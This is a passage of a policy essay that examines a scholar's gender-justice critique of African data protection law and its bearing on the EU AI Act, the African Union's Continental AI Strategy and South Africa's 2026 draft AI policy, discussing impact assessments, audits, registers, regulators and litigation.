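ITU told a Namibian audience that common data protection rules would remove obstacles to the movement of data within SADC and give people the same level of protection in every member state. Chair partly agrees. She writes that alignment eases regional trade and helps with security across borders.

The Model Law also saves time for a country without any rules by providing a ready set of rights, including access to one's data and the correction of errors, and an independent authority that can investigate and fine. Shared rights are easier to publicise too, because a campaign that explains them in Lusaka can be reused in Harare with few changes. And the alternative to a European model may be much worse than the law Chair would like. Her chapter quotes an African civil society declaration, which says that many governments lack the technical and legal resources to legislate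 well on digital rights, and the political will to protect them. She adds that laws that do not follow Europe's often concentrate on cybercrime and terrorism or on restricting criticism of the government.

More recent work has developed the case against copying the GDPR. CIPIT's *Challenges of Using Risk-Based Approaches to Anchor Epistemic Data Justice* examines whether risk-based data protection, a central idea of the GDPR, serves rural women in Kenya and Tanzania. Under the Kenyan rules it describes, an organisation has to carry out an impact assessment only if the processing poses high risks, and a security incident counts as a breach only if it presents a real risk of harm. Both rules therefore depend on who estimates the risk. A company in Nairobi may see little danger in a leaked list of clinic appointments that a woman in a village where everyone knows her husband would consider very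 dangerous. Bobina (2024), in *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*, goes further by proposing an Afro-feminist approach to data governance with its own pillars. Chair was one of that paper's reviewers.

Chair is open to foreign models. She suggests starting reform from the Yogyakarta Principles, which UN and academic experts drew up to explain how human rights law applies to sexual orientation and gender identity. She also relies on the UN's special rapporteur on privacy and on the Feminist Principles of the Internet. As an African basis, she cites the right to self-determination in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but the Charter gives that right to peoples, and she needs one that belongs to individuals.

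Her complaint, then, is about which foreign standards a country borrows and who checks them before they become law. Several of her proposals would fit into a statute modelled on the GDPR. She wants data protection authorities to run awareness campaigns with gender-justice activists and to track complaints that involve gender or sexuality. She also wants impact assessments to cover inferences about groups, the gap she identified in her work on profiling. A legislature could take the European text, delete section 15(4), define gender and add these duties.

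### From data protection to AI rules

Chair's detailed argument is about data protection. Neither the paper nor the chapter covers the EU's 2024 AI Act, so applying her argument to it is an inference.

Her account of how rules spread also applies to the EU's AI Act. Like the GDPR, the Act covers foreign companies that sell into the European market, so African developers who want European customers will have a reason to follow it. Her critique of consent is less relevant to the Act, which mostly puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, regardless of what their users have agreed to.

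An African copy of the Act would help the people Chair worries about in one respect. The Act classes several uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and recruitment (including targeted job advertisements), and requires safeguards for them. A regulator enforcing such a law could examine the system that decides who sees a job advert, even if the women who weren't shown it never find out and complain. But the list reflects European priorities, and an African legislature would have to ask what is missing from it.

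The Act also bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as a photograph of someone's face, to infer their sexual orientation or sex life. That ban would matter more in a country that imprisons gay people than in Europe. But it exempts some categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. A legislature that copied the exemption without considering what its own police prosecute would repeat the mistake of section 15(4).

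## What her position asks of national AI strategies and the African Union

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants AI for, and Chair has asked since 2018 who takes part in that decision. The Africa Internet Governance Forum met in Khartoum from 4 to 6 November that year (African IGF, *The African Internet Governance Forum*, 2018). The African Union Commission hosts the forum's secretariat. In an essay on the meeting, Chair pointed out that the panel leading the conversation on AI was all male.

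Chair asked who designs and introduces AI systems, who writes the policies for them, and who is most likely to feel the effects. Only one of the six forum recommendations she lists mentions gender, and it concerns smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Those on national policy, legal frameworks and training do not mention women. Yet she expected women to have a lot at stake, partly because developers were focusing on automating low-end work, which women mostly do.

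She also called for baseline studies of how widely Africans were using AI, alongside policies to regulate it. Without a record of how many women got loans before lenders adopted automated scoring, for example, a regulator could not tell whether the scoring had made things worse. Research ICT Africa was planning case studies at the time, including one on AI and gender. More than seven years later, the records were still poor. At a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), the policy researcher Chinasa Okolo said that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" brought up material on African Americans.

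Chair ended the essay by hoping that AI would not become "another 'pink phone' solution". She doesn't explain the phrase, but manufacturers have sold women ordinary handsets in pink. In her own research, the obstacles to women getting online were prices, skills, crime and, as she later told TechCabal, men's control of the phones. The AI equivalent might be a farming chatbot with a woman's name and voice, which a woman can use only when her husband hands her the phone. A ministry could report the chatbot as a gender project even though it removed none of these obstacles.

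### Growth as the reason for a strategy

Chair's first detailed example of a national AI policy came from South Africa, where the government had set up a commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2019 and planned to teach coding and robotics to children from the age of six. She objected that the government was pursuing economic growth through this programme and presumed that jobs would follow. In her later chapter, she added that policymakers wanted the country to be "compliant enough for global trade".

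Chair objects that growth reaches people unevenly. South African women earn around 70 per cent of what men earn each month and are less likely to be in the labour market. If new jobs go first to people who already have technical training and a good internet connection, women may be the last to benefit. Chair would keep the economic aim and add protection from discrimination and people's right to choose whether to be visible in data and whether to use the technology.

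Chair is somewhat hard on the government when she writes that its approach does not address inequality, since her own chapter notes that a 2019 white paper on science policy included commitments to tackle poverty, inequality and unemployment, the same three problems she names. She disagrees with the government's expectation that growth would reduce inequality, and expects inequality to determine who benefits from growth.

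Chair turned to African AI strategies in general at the 2022 Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa. In captions that the IGF (2022) published, she says that drafters should start with "why", because a government's reason for making a policy shapes what goes into it. She described three common reasons:

- Governments expect investment in technology to raise GDP.
- Computer science departments push for research and development, which often has links to state security.
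- Governments want to take part in global forums and markets, as when they passed data protection laws in response to the GDPR.

She contrasted these with rules on sharing intimate images without consent, which civil society had pressed for because people were being harmed. Chair was speaking off the cuff and named no particular strategy, so her list is best read as a hypothesis about why governments write AI strategies. It has some support from Yilma and Wodajo, two legal scholars who reviewed recent African instruments and found considerable emphasis on AI's opportunities.

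Chair accepts growth as a goal. At a February 2026 event covered in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), she said the Masakhane African Languages Hub wanted AI tools that would bring "economic growth, health, and social benefit". She also argued that public digital services have to work in the languages people speak, or they will leave most people behind. A government's AI strategy could make this language requirement a condition for buying any new system.

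### Who would answer to whom

Chair proposes tools for accountability in her chapter and in her 2020 study, *My Data Rights*, but she says less about who would enforce them.

| Proposal | Who does the work | To whom they would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-aware impact assessment | The organisation that wants to use the system | The data protection regulator |
| Audit for gendered harm | An outside auditor, with the organisation's cooperation | The regulator, and the public if the results are published |
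| Register of AI systems | Companies and agencies that use AI | The body that keeps the register |
| Oversight body | A new public authority | Parliament and the courts |
| Test litigation | Civil society groups and lawyers, who bring the case | The company or agency answers to the court |
| Independent civil society | Groups that advise, campaign and review systems | The communities they work with |

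Suppose a bank plans to use a new model to score loan applications from townships. Before launch, the bank would carry out an impact assessment to determine which data the model uses, whether it can infer an applicant's gender or sexuality, and which groups it would disadvantage. The bank benefits from finding no problems, so the assessment does little good unless the regulator reads it and can demand changes.

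Much of the cost of an assessment is the same for a lender with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so early rules could burden small African firms most. A legislature could reduce this burden by requiring full assessments only for decisions with serious consequences, such as loans and hiring, and by giving small firms a standard form.

An audit would check the model once the bank is using it. The auditor would compare approvals and repayments for women and men, which requires knowing each borrower's gender. This creates some tension with Chair's wish for data protection law to treat gender as sensitive. She asks states and companies to monitor their systems for gender bias, so she must accept that somebody will hold the data, but she doesn't say who. An auditor could keep the records of which borrowers are women and men separately from the bank. A list of gay or transgender borrowers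 is much harder to justify in a country that prosecutes them, so an auditor there may have to test the model with invented applicants instead.

Registers let people find out that a system exists, which they often don't know even when it has been assessed or audited. The Mozilla Foundation reports that Chair wants research to help develop registers showing where organisations use AI and what effect it has. An activist could use a register to find a system that targets job adverts, for example, and ask for its audit. A register could also show where the state bought its surveillance cameras and who owns the footage, questions Chair raised in Addis Ababa. She suspected that some suppliers were using African streets to train their software to recognise Black faces.

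All of this requires a regulator with staff, money and legal powers. One of the activists Chair surveyed in 2020 complained that South Africa's Information Regulator would have no enforcement powers until 2021. Expertise is still scarce. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told the February 2026 panel that most African governments lacked the technical talent to carry out AI policy, and that many thought "AI is ChatGPT". A new oversight body would have to recruit from the same small pool as the existing regulator, which could weaken both. Giving the existing regulator a specialist team might work better at first.

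Even a competent regulator may have little power over a foreign company. Chair recalled that WhatsApp was slow to respond when South Africa summoned it over its new privacy policy, and she said large firms convert an African fine into dollars and see "small change". This makes the objection about local firms more serious, because a small lender in Johannesburg cannot ignore its regulator in the same way. Strict rules with weak enforcement could cost African companies more than the foreign ones that worry Chair most. She thinks only collaboration will hold those companies to account. For example, several regulators could investigate a company jointly, so that it risks losing more than one market.

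Test litigation depends less on the regulator. Lawyers choose a case with clear facts and try to win a ruling that will protect other people in the same position. For the township applicant, they might rely on POPIA's rule on automated profiles. They would need evidence of how the bank's model works, which a register and published audits would help provide. Lawyers may also be able to use Africa's treaty on women's rights, which, according to the Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants*, requires states to tackle all forms of discrimination against women through legislation. Litigation is slow, though, and a claimant whose sexuality a company has exposed may have to discuss it in court.

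Chair wants civil society groups to advise lawmakers, run awareness campaigns and help review AI systems. She wants the state or donors to pay them enough to make decisions "without any interference from the technical community". State money would protect a group from companies' influence but could make it reluctant to criticise the police or a ministry. Donors set their own conditions, and some of the largest in this field are technology companies, including two that fund the Hub. Chair doesn't propose a solution to this. A fund with several contributors and an independent board would at least prevent any single contributor from stopping a project it disliked.

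### The Continental AI Strategy

Chair does not seem to have published an assessment of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. Applying her proposals to it means asking which body is responsible for each promise about gender, where the money for it comes from and how to measure the result.

The strategy looks much better on participation than the panel in Khartoum. Tech Policy Press' *Against All Odds* reports one interviewee's account that women played a leading role in drafting it, and names the consultant Rachel Adams, an expert on AI policy and gender rights. Chair had cited Adams's work in her chapter for the warning that women might be the last to benefit from the Fourth Industrial Revolution, so at least one person who worked on the strategy knew that argument well.

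The wider public had less opportunity to contribute. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori describe consultations meant to broaden understanding of the continent's needs and raise awareness of AI's risks. The African Union held one of them online, from 19 to 24 April 2024. An audience member at the February 2026 panel said that 64 per cent of Africans had no internet access, and women are less likely than men to be online. An online meeting saves people the cost of a flight, but it cannot reach most of the women whose circumstances Chair wants policymakers to understand.

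The strategy's stated principles include inclusion, diversity, human rights and dignity. In the foreword, the African Union presents AI as a way to "generate new businesses for women and youth", which is the language of growth that Chair distrusts. Responsibility for the strategy as a whole is fairly clear. The African Union Commission has to write a five-year implementation plan, coordinate research and hold an annual conference on AI safety. It also has to raise money, though that instruction does not give it a budget. Member states are supposed to write their own strategies and develop skilled workers.

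The gender commitments are even weaker when it comes to enforcement. In July 2026, two years after the Executive Council endorsed the strategy, CIPIT found that governments had not yet turned continental principles into working requirements on gender, including for impact assessments. A working requirement might oblige every ministry that buys an AI system to publish the system's error rates for women and men within a year. Citizens could then check whether the ministry had complied, which they cannot do with a commitment to inclusion.

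CIPIT also notes that women do much of the work in African food production and increasingly use mobile financial services, both sectors that governments want AI to develop. A government that funds AI for farming without asking what women farmers need could miss a large share of the people it hopes to help.

The African Union could make some of these duties binding by treaty, but that would take a long time. Chair found in 2020 that only eight countries had ratified the Malabo Convention, six years after its adoption. The Commission could act faster by putting a model impact assessment and a common register format in its implementation plan. National regulators could adopt both without waiting for a treaty, and small firms selling in several countries would have one form to complete.

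### South Africa's draft policy and the national picture

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public sixty days to comment. The policy's headline vision begins with "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction", according to Afriwise's *Speak Now or Forever Hold Your Peace* (2026). The word "inclusive" addresses part of Chair's criticism, although the vision still puts growth and jobs first. The government's parliamentary briefing on the draft also addresses part of it. Global Compliance News reports that officials talked about distributing AI's benefits and risks more evenly and were concerned that too few organisations controlled the technology.

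The draft came closest to Chair's proposals in its approach to oversight. Michalsons' *South African AI Policy Guidance and Overview* describes a system in which existing regulators would work alongside new oversight bodies, with strict rules for high-risk uses and more freedom elsewhere. This would spare many small firms the cost of full compliance. But the draft did not specify which uses count as high-risk, a decision that matters greatly for women. A financial regulator would probably consider credit scoring, but it is less clear which sector's regulator would examine the algorithm that determines who sees a job advert, so that algorithm could go unexamined.

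The government expected to finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year and then introduce sector strategies and regulation from 2027/28. On that timetable, the first AI rules would come at least seven years after Chair's study of South African law.

The consultation illustrates why she wants paid, independent civil society groups. The draft was 86 pages long. Afriwise urges companies that develop, use or buy AI to read it carefully, and large companies can pay lawyers to do so. Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance told the February 2026 panel that, in survey data, 75 per cent of South Africans knew very little about AI. Few women in Khayelitsha are likely to comment to the department on high-risk thresholds unless an organisation they trust has time to explain what the thresholds mean for them.

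Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) reports that Ghana and Zimbabwe launched national AI strategies that spring, while Kenya opened a consultation on an AI policy and an AI bill. The Kenyan bill matters most for Chair's purposes because a statute could require companies to assess or register their systems. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest when Tech Labari rated twenty countries on a twelve-point scale in October 2025. But most national plans still lacked money and monitoring, and a gender commitment in such a plan has the same weakness. Much of what Chair asks for would also improve these strategies for men.

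### Being in the room

Chair complained about the Khartoum panel, but figures presented at her session in Addis Ababa suggest that adding women would not solve the problem. At the 2021 Internet Governance Forum, 48 per cent of attendees identified as female, yet about 84 per cent of sessions did not engage with gender. The organisers inferred the second figure from session descriptions, so they may have missed some discussions, but the gap is large. Not all women want to talk about gender, and those who do may not control the agenda.

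Similarly, women helped lead the drafting of the Continental AI Strategy, but the requirements on gender were still missing two years later. The Stimson Center credits women with growing influence over Rwanda's AI plans and Kenya's data plans, but finds that gender is often an afterthought when governments carry out such plans. Including women among the drafters seems to improve the text, but it does much less for the budget and enforcement that follow.

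Foreign organisations also have some influence over national strategies. In another session at the 2022 forum, Yolanda Lannquist of The Future Society, a US-based non-profit, said it had led the development of AI strategies for Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia (IGF, 2022). It worked with government ministries and Germany's development agency, and she said she wanted to share recommendations for inclusive policy. Foreign specialists can supply skills that a ministry lacks, but they don't have to live under the policy. A local women's group may also find it hard to tell whether the ministry or the consultant made a particular choice.

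Chair has warned about these imbalances herself. Her chapter recommends consulting civil society but concedes that "power dynamics may challenge the meaningful engagement of civil society". In her 2026 interview on language data, she said that people who have spent years digitising their own languages may miss a meeting because a visa comes too late or they can't afford the flight. A government could fix those problems fairly cheaply. Making officials act on what they hear is harder, and for that Chair relies on the audits, registers and court cases that let outsiders check the result.

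Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) recommends going beyond consultation to "genuine co-production", in which researchers, officials, technical experts and civil society write the framework together over a sustained period. This would give activists a say before a ministry has settled its aims, while Chair's question about "why" is still open. It also takes far more unpaid time from small organisations, which would make her funding proposal more urgent.

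Chair sees limits to such cooperation. She told the 2022 forum that activists should not try to turn a government into a feminist organisation "because they never will do that". She advised them to work out what each government wants and who inside it can help. For example, an official who cares only about growth might still support an audit that finds creditworthy women whom banks have turned away.
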